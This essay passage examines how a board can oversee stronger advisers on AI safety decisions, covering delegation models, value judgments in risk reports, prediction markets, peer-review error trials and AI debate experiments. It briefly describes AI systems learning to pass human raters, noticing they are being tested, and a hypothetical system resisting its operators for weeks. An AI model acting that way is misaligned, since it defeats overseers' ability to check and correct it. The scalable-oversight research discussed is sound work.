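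Garfagnini and colleagues' model fits ratification better than the choice of scale does, because the decider can only accept or reject. Suppose the advisers' evidence gives them a probability that a plan is sound, and that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The board gains 1 from a sound plan and loses 2 from an unsound one, so it would approve only plans that are at least two-thirds likely to be sound. The advisers value a sound plan at 2 instead of 1, so they recommend any plan that is more likely sound than not.

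The board should still follow the advisers, because the plans they recommend are sound 75% of the time on average, which is above the board's own threshold. The board gains 0.125 per plan, compared with 0.167 if it could see the evidence, so it keeps three-quarters of the value. Delegating would give the same result, because the advisers would approve the same plans that they now recommend. Keeping the vote therefore makes no difference in this setting as long as the board has no information of its own.

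If the board does have its own information, perhaps from a red team, Garfagnini and colleagues find that keeping the decision is strictly better than delegating it. The board can then overrule the advisers when its own evidence is strong and follow them when it isn't. They also cite a contrary result for choices of degree. In Crawford and Sobel's setting, the adviser communicates less when the decider is better informed.

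The more harm an unsound plan would do, the less bias the board can accept in its advisers. In the example, the board should follow advisers who value success up to four times as much as it does. If the loss from an unsound plan is 20 instead of 2, that limit falls to about 2.1 times.

### If the bias might be extreme

The board exists because of doubt about its advisers' values, so it wouldn't know how biased they are, though everything so far assumes that it does. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model to an expert whose bias is uncertain, and found that the decider can then do better by keeping control and asking for advice.

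A rough calculation shows how a small risk can have this effect. In the choice-of-scale example, suppose the advisers' bias is 0.05 with 99% probability and 2 with 1% probability. Advisers with a bias of 2 want a system far larger than any the board could think right. If they decide, they build it, and the board loses 4. This 1% risk raises the average loss from delegation from 0.0025 to about 0.042.

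If the board keeps the decision, the extreme advisers can do no more than send the highest of the three messages every time. The board allows for this by responding to that message with a slightly smaller system, 0.726 instead of 0.733. Its average loss rises from 0.016 to about 0.017. The loss would be the same if the extreme bias were 200 instead of 2, because the board never picks anything above 0.726. Taking advice becomes the better choice once the chance of a bias of 2 exceeds about one in 290.

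Limited delegation does better than either. If the board lets the advisers choose anything up to 1, the extreme ones always choose 1 and the average loss is only about 0.006. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's managers could limit delegation by ruling out projects beforehand. They ruled out more as conflict became more likely, as they should in theory.

Both the limit and the board's own choice contain the damage only if the board understands what it is authorising. If the advisers misdescribe the plan, as they could in the agenda-setter example, the board's vote gives no more protection than full delegation. This reliance on the board's understanding is probably the weakest point in any argument for ratification based on these models.

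Squared error also gives disasters too little weight. On this scale, everything the advisers know is worth 0.083. If extreme advisers would cause a disaster with a loss of 100, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of having such advisers adds 0.1 to the expected loss from delegating, which is more than their knowledge could offset. In a race, delegating could again be the better option, because a board that acts on vague advice, or refuses to act, might also end in disaster.

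### Who really decides, and who does the work

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser already knows the answer, but in research somebody has to find it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a boss and a subordinate who can each put effort into investigating a set of possible projects. If the boss learns what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, the best she can do is approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could leave her with something much worse. She still has formal authority, but he has real authority, meaning effective control over the decision.

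Advisers put in less effort when they might be overruled. Suppose that the board, helped by a strong red team, reaches its own conclusion 60% of the time. The advisers' findings then affect the outcome only 40% of the time, so their incentive to investigate is 40% of what it would be if nobody else were investigating. If the advisers had the final say, and valued the board's preferred project half as much as their own, their incentive would be 70% of that level. The gap closes as the advisers' and the board's aims converge, because advisers lose nothing when they are overruled by a board that wants the same things.

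On conceptual questions the board would rarely reach a conclusion of its own. The advisers would therefore have little reason to put in less effort, but they would also have nearly all the real authority. Needing the board's approval discourages advisers mainly on questions where the board can check their advice.

Differing aims also affect what the advisers tell the board. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims are far enough from his boss's does better to withhold information that would help her investigate, because she might use it to overrule him. If the subordinate holds formal authority himself, she can't overrule him, and he gains from her being better informed. A board that keeps the final say might therefore find its advisers less willing to teach it the subject.

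Two of their assumptions are doubtful here. They assume that the subordinate's favourite project always does the boss some good, but value drift might make that false. They note that she can guard against harmful projects by refusing to approve anything until he gives her evidence that rules them out. But that evidence must be what they call hard information, which she can verify once she has it, and conceptual research provides little of that.

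They also assume that the subordinate works for private benefits such as career prospects. Advisers who cared mainly about a safe outcome might work hard no matter who decided, but the board can't assume that they have this motive.

Aghion and Tirole suggest a compromise in which the subordinate may start a project without permission and the boss can stop it later. The boss loses something by stopping it, so she intervenes only when the stakes are high, and the subordinate keeps more of his initiative. This would suit experiments and small trials, but not the release of a powerful system, which may be impossible to stop afterwards.

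### Judgment that doesn't fit into a recommendation

All these models assume that the adviser could communicate what he knows if he wanted to. But researchers also rely on tacit judgment, which they can use but can't fully explain. An experienced mathematician may sense that an approach will fail long before she can say why. Some of the value of such judgment is lost when someone else decides, even if everyone wants the same thing. *Delegation as a signal* (Franaszek, 2021) models a team with perfectly aligned aims in which the manager, rather than the expert, has knowledge that can't be communicated. The board might also have tacit knowledge, such as a sense of what the public would tolerate.

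Advisers can pass on some of the judgment they can't explain by giving only their conclusion. A board that trusted its adviser could act on "Drop approach B, though I can't tell you why", but it would no longer be checking the advice. A board that requires reasons would have to reject the recommendation.

A bare conclusion also covers only one question. Much of a good researcher's advantage comes from research taste, the ability to choose which problem to work on, which odd result to pursue and when to give up. She makes such choices many times a week, often without noticing. The board could ask for her view on each question it thought of, but many of the important questions would occur only to her.

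Small advantages of this kind can add up quickly. For example, a result might require ten correct research choices in a row. If enhanced advisers choose correctly 80% of the time and unenhanced people 60%, the advisers get all ten right about 11% of the time and the unenhanced people about 0.6%, which makes the advisers almost eighteen times as likely to succeed. If the board makes two of the ten choices on its own judgment, the chance of success falls from 11% to about 6%. These numbers exaggerate the effect, because real researchers can notice mistakes and go back, but they show why a board should be reluctant to take over many small choices.

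Leaving those choices to the advisers might improve their advice on the large ones. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) finds that giving an adviser control of one activity can make him communicate better about another, and that the gain can outweigh the loss of control. This works when the activities are complementary, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Running experiments and planning a safe trial might be complementary. If the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse. Dividing a fixed budget between approaches A and B seems closer to this case. The board would therefore have some reason to leave experiments to the advisers and keep control of how much each approach gets.

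Park and Squintani (2025) find that a leader with more than one adviser may have to exclude a loyal one to keep a better-informed one truthful.

The better the advisers' tacit judgment is, the more the board loses by insisting on reasons. Researchers usually develop this judgment by making many choices and seeing how they turn out. An enhanced adviser could do so by running experiments on existing systems, and her hunches about the next experiment would probably deserve a lot of trust. Nobody has had the same practice with superintelligence, so her hunch about whether a theory will hold for it might be much less reliable, even if she felt it strongly.

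## Can advisers settle the facts while deciders keep the value choices?

Advisers whose values differ from the board's have a reason to slant their recommendations. The board might do better to ask them only what is true and what each option would lead to, instead of what to do, and then decide for itself which consequences it wants. Surgeons and patients already divide decisions this way. The surgeon knows the odds of dying during the operation, and the patient decides whether walking without pain is worth the risk.

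Raising someone's intelligence should make her better at predicting what an AI system will do, but it gives her no special right to decide how much danger other people should accept. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) likewise argues, on democratic grounds, that a society's goals should be set by its legitimate institutions rather than by a handful of experts.

Dividing the work this way could also let the board get more from the advisers' evidence than it gets from recommendations. In the earlier example, the advisers valued a sound plan twice as much as the board did, and their recommendations preserved three-quarters of the value of their evidence. If they had instead truthfully reported the probability that each plan was sound, the board could have applied its own two-thirds standard and kept all of that value.

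However, advisers who want a plan approved can report a 70% chance of success when they believe it is 60%. Dividing the work does not by itself prevent this. Even honest advisers might be unable to provide facts without making value choices.

### Institutions built on the division

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what people later called a science court, for policy disputes in which experts disagreed. Each side would argue its case, and judges would rule on the disputed facts. Martin (1977), in *Proposed "Science Court"*, explains that the court would not decide government policy or make recommendations. Garfield, in *Contemplating a Science Court*, uses President Reagan's missile defence programme as an example. The court could have judged whether the system was technically feasible and left the political and moral questions to others.

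A presidential advisory group recommended a science court in 1976, but the response was lukewarm and the court never became a regular part of American policymaking. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, identified a practical difficulty in that a referee has to turn a quarrel into statements that evidence could confirm or refute, but has no power to make hostile opponents cooperate. He found it disturbing that people knew so little about whether anyone could do the job. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk raises a deeper objection in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), arguing that people can't debate the science separately from how they mean to use it.

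Roger Pielke Jr. gives advisers a different job in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An honest broker sets out a wide range of options and leaves the decider to narrow it, whereas an advocate tries to narrow the choice to one option. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment worked somewhat like an honest broker, publishing reports that generally described several policies without choosing one. Congress closed it in 1995 while cutting its own spending, so the closure is only weak evidence against the method. An honest broker would be useful to a board whose advisers might otherwise offer only the scales 6, 8 and 10. But nobody can list every option, so even an honest broker has to judge which differences between options matter.

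One radical proposal would replace advisers with a betting market. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that people "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on how high it would be with and without a proposed policy. The government would adopt the policy if the market predicted higher welfare with it. Bets on the option not chosen would be cancelled. Hanson (2013) works through thirty-three design issues in a longer paper, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*

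Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a 2025 trial. Optimism, a blockchain project, wanted to fund applications that would attract deposits to its network. A market with 430 forecasters and the project's usual Grants Council each picked five of the same 22 applicants, and two of their picks were the same. The market's five attracted about $32.5 million more in deposits over the next 84 days than the council's five, mainly because of one applicant that the council had ranked sixth. The market also chose the worst performer of all. Its forecasts for its five picks added up to about $239 million, roughly $200 million too high. The forecasters were using play money, so they lost no real money by exaggerating.

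This is thin evidence about the market's skill, but it shows how hard it is to write a purely factual question. Forecasters had to estimate each applicant's growth if it received a grant. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* notes that whether the grant would cause that growth is a separate question. A market could therefore favour applicants that would have grown anyway. A critic in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* complained that the contest had turned the council into "trader-like" forecasters of one number, when its real work included judging how applicants would use the money and whether they suited the project's aims. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that a handful of people may choose the values built into such a question, even if a routine vote approves it.

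A second trial is closer to the arrangement between the board and its advisers. *GIP-145* (kas.eth, 2026) proposed a nine-month trial at GnosisDAO, an organisation whose members vote with tokens. Each proposal would be shown with a market's estimate of its effect on the token's price, which voters could ignore. The members approved the plan in February 2026 with 99.8% in favour.

Markets have a further problem when the best-informed traders care about profit. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm, who showed that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse option to win. Suppose a trader knows that approach A has an 80% chance of success and B has 60%, while the market puts them at 75% and 20%. He can make more money by correcting the price of B, but only if the board chooses B. So he pushes B up to 60% and A down to 50%.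 The board picks B, his false bets on A are cancelled, and he keeps his profit on B.

The board would also struggle to settle the bets. Nobody collects winnings if a superintelligence kills everyone, so traders have no reason to price in that risk. Researchers have designed markets that settle without anyone observing the outcome, but *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that these keep traders truthful only if everyone starts from the same beliefs before learning anything private. It would be strange to assume this of enhanced and unenhanced people.

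### What the word "safe" hides

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that even a scientist without prejudices has to make value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. An inspector should want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

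In the board's case, the advisers might be 95% confident that approach A is safe. The board could wrongly approve A when it is unsafe, or wrongly refuse it when it is safe. Suppose wrongful approval is k times as bad as wrongful refusal, and count the harm of a wrongful refusal as 1. If the advisers' confidence is p, the expected harm is k(1 − p) from approving and p from refusing, so approving is better if p is above k/(k + 1).

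| k | Confidence needed | Cost of approving at 95% | Cost of refusing at 95% | What the advisers tell the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.95 | "A is safe" |
| 19 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | Could go either way |
| 99 | 99% | 4.95 | 0.95 | "We can't call A safe" |

The evidence is the same in every row. If the advisers use 9 and the board would have used 99, they tell the board that A is safe, and the board approves a plan it should refuse by its own standards. Nobody has lied, and the members may believe they made all the value choices themselves.

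A difference in values affects this decision only if it moves k across 19. Advisers whose k moved from 9 to 15 would give the same report, but a move from 15 to 25 would reverse it. For a system that might kill everyone, the board could reasonably choose a k far above 99. If k were a million, the board would need about 99.9999% confidence, which an argument that nobody can test is very unlikely to provide.

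### Reporting a probability instead

The advisers could avoid the word "safe" and report the 95%. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought that scientists in general should report probabilities and leave accepting and rejecting hypotheses to others. In his example, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus might be high enough to justify vaccinating a pet monkey but too low for a child. A scientist who declares the batch clean or contaminated can't suit both the vet and the doctor with one verdict, but if she reports the probability, each can apply a different standard.

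Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 95%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and so must judge that the estimate is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view assumed there was a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. Textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to them, contrary to his advice.

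For a single yes-or-no decision, Rudner's regress seems less damaging than it first appears. If the advisers think the right figure is equally likely to be 91% or 99%, the board should act as if it were 95%, and nobody has to declare the estimate accurate enough. Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* also defends Jeffrey's reply, using theories of rational belief.

But somebody still has to decide when to stop investigating. Another year of work might move the figure to 80% or to 99%, and whether that is worth the wait depends on how much harm the delay would do. Reporting standards can also force choices. If the board's form allows only "likely", "very likely" and "almost certain", the advisers have to decide which way to round. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion on similar practical grounds.

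### Value choices inside the research

Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that scientists make value choices long before they write a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Researchers gave rats one of three doses, or none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the same slides and reported different cancer rates.

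Researchers had to decide how to classify each doubtful slide. Calling too many healthy would make dioxin look less dangerous and lead to weak regulation, while calling too many cancerous would lead to needless regulation. Which mistake a researcher should try harder to avoid depends on how she weighs health against economic costs. An industry-sponsored re-examination of the slides helped to weaken water standards in Maine. The cancer rate that officials saw could have depended on hundreds of judgments about doubtful slides.

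Douglas considers letting outsiders make the value choices for the scientists. The outsiders would have to follow the research at every stage and have the power to change it. The scientists would have much less freedom and would probably feel some resentment. For the board, this would mean a return to fifty hours of meetings a week.

The outsiders might also miss the choices that matter most. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, several physicists working on the bomb realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe investigated and found the probability vanishingly small. Douglas points out that few people outside the bomb project could have thought of the danger. The board could hardly weigh a risk that none of its advisers had mentioned, and an adviser who no longer cared about such a risk might never look for it.

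Betz thinks careful reporting can deal with most of this. Researchers facing doubtful slides can give a range of cancer rates instead of choosing one. They can repeat the analysis under different models and thresholds and show how the result changes. They can also make the value choice a condition, as in "if you accept this error rate, then the substance is harmful". When they know very little, they should say so. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding and matches the form of each statement to the level of knowledge behind it. The levels range from barely understanding a process to being able to give a full probability distribution.

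Betz holds that researchers can always hedge a claim until it is as certain as "coal burns" and the risk of error no longer matters in practice. His method should work well for the parts of the board's problem that resemble dioxin slides. But checking every combination of choices quickly becomes impossible. Ten doubtful choices with two options each give 1,024 versions of the analysis, so the advisers would still have to select which ones to show.

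Hedging is also least helpful on the conceptual questions the board needs its advisers for. The advisers could say with near certainty that approach A might fail in a system much more capable than the trial ones, but the board already knew that. It wants to know how likely they think the failure is, and nobody can make that judgment as certain as the fact that coal burns. Jeffrey's method would at least give the board a number to use, though the board would have little way to check how the advisers arrived at it.

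### When advisers change the concepts

Research sometimes replaces the terms people use to ask their questions. Rudner discusses a dispute about this between the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine. Carnap thought choosing a framework of concepts was a practical decision, while questions within the framework were factual. Quine denied that anyone could draw this line sharply. If Quine was right, a board can't simply make the practical decisions at the start and leave the facts to its advisers.

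By the 1960s, for example, machines could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead. Whether a patient was dead then seemed to be a question a neurologist could answer with tests, but the new definition also affected when doctors could switch off the machines and when surgeons could take organs for transplant. The committee gave both effects as reasons for adopting it. Lay people could understand the old and new definitions and argue about the change, but deciders might be unable to do that with a concept from an enhanced adviser.

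Suppose the board asks whether a system built with approach A would let people switch it off. The advisers reply that this question makes little sense for a system running as thousands of copies. They propose judging the system by its "restorability" instead, meaning whether people could undo its effects within a month. They estimate a 98% chance that a system built with A would have this property.

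The new concept may well be better, but a system that resisted its operators for three weeks could still count as restorable, and the board might strongly object to that system. If the board accepted the new term as a technical correction, it would change what it was asking for. To guard against this, the board could ask for concrete cases that meet one term's definition but not the other's, and judge each one. A red team could look for cases the advisers had left out.

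Betz leaves open a related objection about what philosophers call thick concepts, words such as "cruel" that both describe and evaluate. "Safe" and "under human control" are probably thick concepts too. The advisers can replace these words with measurements, but choosing which measurements capture what matters about "control" is partly a value choice.

### When advice changes what deciders want

The strict division treats the board's values as settled before the advisers speak, but people often discover what they want by learning what is possible. Suppose the board at first cares only about preventing disaster and getting the benefits of AI quickly. The advisers then present evidence that the trial systems can suffer, and some members who had never thought about the welfare of software begin to care about it. These members have gained a new goal, not just a better way to pursue an old one,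 and they may be right to change their minds.

If the board had to fix its values before hearing any advice, it would lose improvements like this one. If the board can revise its values freely, the advisers can affect those values as well as its beliefs, for instance by choosing which true facts to emphasize, and that can become a form of persuasion.

One partial test, based on the definition of value drift, is whether the members would have agreed beforehand that such a fact ought to change what they wanted. Many people would agree in advance that evidence of suffering should count. The test is harder to use if the case for a change depends on moral reasoning that the members can't follow. They would then be deferring to the advisers on a moral question, which needs a different justification from deferring on a factual one.

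The board could write down its priorities before the advisers report, and record any later change with its reasons. It could also give the same facts to a group that had never met the advisers and see whether that group's priorities moved in the same direction. A similar change in both groups wouldn't prove the change right, but the board would have reason to re-examine one that appeared only among people who had spent months with the advisers.

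### What the board can ask for

The board can insist on probabilities instead of verdicts and set its own threshold for action. It might be wise to keep that threshold secret until the advisers have reported, because advisers who know that the board requires 90% could adjust their estimates to exceed it.

The advisers can show how the ranking of several options depends on the board's values. The table below uses invented estimates for the options the board considered earlier. The disaster figure includes the risk that a competitor builds something dangerous first. V is the number of years of delay the board considers as bad as a disaster. The last three columns give each option's average harm, measured in years of delay.

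| Option | Chance of disaster | Delay | V = 20 | V = 100 | V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build A at full scale | 5% | None | **1.0** | 5.0 | 50 |
| Small trial of A first | 3% | 1 year | 1.6 | **4.0** | 31 |
| Two more years of work, then a trial | 2% | 3 years | 3.4 | 5.0 | **23** |

Building at once is best if V is below 50, the small trial is best between 50 and 200, and more work is best above 200. Members can use these ranges to find the best option for their own V, so no adviser has to say which it is. Members who disagree about whether V should be 500 or 5,000 don't need to settle the question, because more work is best at both values.

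The board should choose the table's columns as well as V, because deciding what to measure is a value choice that the advisers would otherwise make. This table leaves out who would control the system and whether the trial systems might suffer, so a board that cared about either would need to ask for it.

The estimates remain a weak point. If the advisers put the chance of disaster after two more years of work at 2.9% instead of 2%, waiting those two years is the best option only when V is above 2,000. A board with V at 1,000 would then choose the small trial instead. The board would still have made every value choice itself, but its decision would have been reversed by a change of less than one percentage point in a number it couldn't check.

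## Can less able reviewers catch a stronger adviser's mistakes?

The board can't redo the work behind an adviser's estimate, but people can often check a result they could never have produced. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is 193,707,721 multiplied by 761,838,257,287. He said finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm the answer within an hour, without knowing how Cole found it or whether he was honest.

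### When checking is easier than producing

Software can now do something similar for proofs. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Its website mentions a 2026 submission of 1.2 million lines that disproves a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Nobody could check a proof of that length by reading it, but a reviewer who trusts the software only needs to read the definitions and the final statement.

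Predictions and working devices can be just as easy to check. A person who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse arrives on time, and a deaf patient can tell whether a hearing implant works. In each case, an untrained person could notice the effect of a mistake before much depended on the answer.

Most claims about safety are claims that something is absent, and these are harder to check than claims that something is present. The board can examine a flaw that a critic points to in approach A, but if an adviser reports that A has no serious flaws, the board has to trust that she searched thoroughly and knew what to look for.

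### Where human judgment is systematically flawed

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine this problem for research done by AI systems. They argue that a plan to use each generation of AI systems to show that the next one is safe could lead people to trust a dangerous system, even if none of the AI systems doing the research was trying to deceive anyone.

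They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A task can be fuzzy without being hard to supervise. For example, it is difficult to define what a bus looks like, but people reliably recognise one in a photograph. Much of Carlsmith's conceptual research would probably count as hard to supervise.

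One such task is deciding what indirect tests show about a system that nobody can safely test directly. Another is combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system has no hidden goals, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about six in a million. If all ten depend on a single assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, that chance is 30%. A reviewer who overlooked the shared assumption could read every paper carefully, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident.

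Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers would miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Two of these seem weaker for enhanced advisers:

- **Training for approval.** Developers train AI systems on human ratings, which removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they don't. Nobody would train an enhanced adviser on thousands of graded answers. She would still learn over the years which arguments the board accepts, and an institution that promoted advisers whose proposals passed would create a milder version of the same pressure.
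- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An AI system might name a test file "scheming_test", which would reveal to the system being tested that it is in a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Enhanced advisers have human brains, so many of their errors should be familiar ones, such as overconfidence or attachment to an old idea, though nobody has been able to check this.

The volume of research is a problem mainly if the advisers use AI systems, because twenty people can't write as much as thousands of copies of an AI. But enhanced researchers would probably give routine work to AI, and the board would then have to worry about the AI's errors as well as the researchers'.

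The other two reasons apply more strongly. AI systems with the same training tend to make the same errors, and advisers might too if they were enhanced by the same method, learned from the same few teachers and read each other's papers. Reviewers may also be unable to follow the arguments. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that solutions for superintelligence may rely on concepts alien to people. That is nearly the purpose of having enhanced advisers, since the board wants them for insights that present researchers can't reach. The advisers could try to teach those concepts, as physicists now teach relativity to undergraduates, but that might take years.

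The paper is an argument, and it includes no measurement of how many errors reviewers would miss. For ordinary research, there are measurements.

### Experiments with planted errors

*Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) describes a trial at a general medical journal. The researchers took a paper that the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number found.

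Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. They sent each reviewer the same three papers, with nine major and five minor errors in each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper. Some then received training, but it had little effect, and the averages for the later papers were only 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject a paper noticed it.

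Adding reviewers helps less than these averages suggest, because some errors are much easier to find than others. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, five reviewers together would find about 82% of them. Suppose instead that each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of spotting each of three obvious errors and a 9% chance of spotting each of six subtle ones. The average is still about 29%, but five reviewers would find nearly all the obvious errors and only 38% of the subtle ones, or 58% overall.

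The journal reviewers understood medical research about as well as the authors did, and the planted errors were of known types. The board's red team would have neither advantage when reviewing enhanced advisers. However, the journal reviewers wrote their reports individually, whereas a red team could work together on a single proposal for several months, so it should find a larger share of the errors it can recognise.

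Training and checklists might help reviewers catch some faults. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports better results on a narrower task. Junior researchers who received training and an online checklist identified inadequate reporting in clinical trials more accurately than the journals' usual process did. They were looking for missing information, which is easier to recognise than a subtle error in the text.

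### Asking one adviser to criticise another

If the red team can't find a flaw, another enhanced adviser might find it and explain it to the board. AI safety researchers have studied a version of this idea, called debate, since 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The researchers hope that defending a lie is harder than refuting it.

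Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The judges couldn't read the story as the AI debaters could, but software showed them which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly without help, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser, and 88% after a debate. When language models were the judges, making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy, while making a single adviser more persuasive lowered it.

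These judges lacked information rather than ability, since they could understand the right passage as well as anyone once a debater quoted it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks such as mathematics and logic, in which nothing was hidden from the judge, but the judge was a weaker language model. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with a lone adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But on these tasks, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone.

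Kenton and colleagues also let the lone adviser choose which answer to defend, as a real adviser would. The judge was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen correctly or not. When an opponent argued back, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice. A board that hears only one side is therefore in most danger when a sincere adviser is mistaken.

More recent experiments have used stronger debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people who weren't experts in the subjects debated, such as the safety of mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The team adapted a design that *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had applied to disputed claims about COVID-19. About half the participants began with a false general belief about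 the subject.

Reading a short debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. Hearing one adviser, who was wrong half the time, barely changed it, from 51% to 49%. Even after a debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% that guessing would give. When participants were at least 85% confident after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments reached that level of confidence.

Carro and colleagues also regrouped individual answers into votes. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 65% accuracy, the best result in the study. In groups that talked after the debate, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. The board might benefit from having its members vote privately before they discuss a case, though groups that had months to investigate could benefit more from discussion.

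Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker judge. One AI system proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second (the critic) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker one judged. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the disagreement rather than checking the claims. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to a single independent criticism.

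Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and these problems have answers that a computer can check, which most safety claims don't. If the pattern holds more widely, an unenhanced red team with no better judgment than the board would add little on the hardest questions. A second enhanced adviser could do more, as long as the board examined her specific objections instead of recording only that the experts disagreed.

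A weak judge may do better when advisers cooperate to resolve a disagreement than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge was 6.3% more accurate on average than after a debate, while two stronger judges did about 3% worse. The result comes from one pair of advisers. Cooperation also carries a risk for the board, because advisers who share a mistake could resolve their disagreement by agreeing on it.

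Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate can handle a full risk assessment. Debaters can break a large claim into smaller ones until they reach one that the judge can decide. But some of the small claims will still require judgment, such as how much an experiment on one system reveals about another. Existing methods also lack a good way to recombine the answers when their errors are related, as in the example of the ten papers.

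### Two proofs that other mathematicians tried to check

Mathematics should be a favourable case for reviewers, because a proof is supposed to contain everything needed to check it. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted three short papers in which he claimed to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but left out many details. By 2006 three teams, none of whose members had found the proof, had between them checked it and written it out at much greater length, and mathematicians accepted it.

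In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four long papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns how the prime factors of two numbers limit those of their sum. The proof used a theory he had developed largely by himself. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him in Kyoto and concluded that a crucial step, Corollary 3.12, had a serious gap. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal based at his own institute published the proof in 2021, but most mathematicians in the field still don't accept it.

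The disagreement has since become more complicated. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, sees a gap in Mochizuki's argument but presents his own broader theory, which includes Mochizuki's as a special case. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, reports that his group has begun to translate the proof into Lean. In April 2026 the group was early in the first of five planned stages, the one that covers the disputed step. He considered the code too bare to make public.

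Mochizuki describes a vicious circle. He tells other mathematicians that the logic of the disputed part is simple, and they find this insulting or impossible to believe. They won't spend years studying the theory without reason to think it is correct, but he believes they can't properly understand the logic without that study. He hopes Lean will break the circle. It might, but critics would still have to check that the definitions and assumptions in the code match those in the papers. He also expects his own group will have to write most of the code for the first two stages, because so few others know the material.

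Perelman was extending a research programme that other specialists already knew. According to Inference (2019), his ideas were clearly new and important even before anyone had verified the proof, which wasn't true of Mochizuki's ideas. Mochizuki's readers included Scholze, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, so a difference in ability doesn't explain why Perelman's proof was so much easier to check. Enhanced advisers who developed their own concepts for a decade could put the board in the position of Mochizuki's readers, with a gap in ability as well. Even Perelman's proof took expert teams about three years to check, and a project in a race might not have that long.

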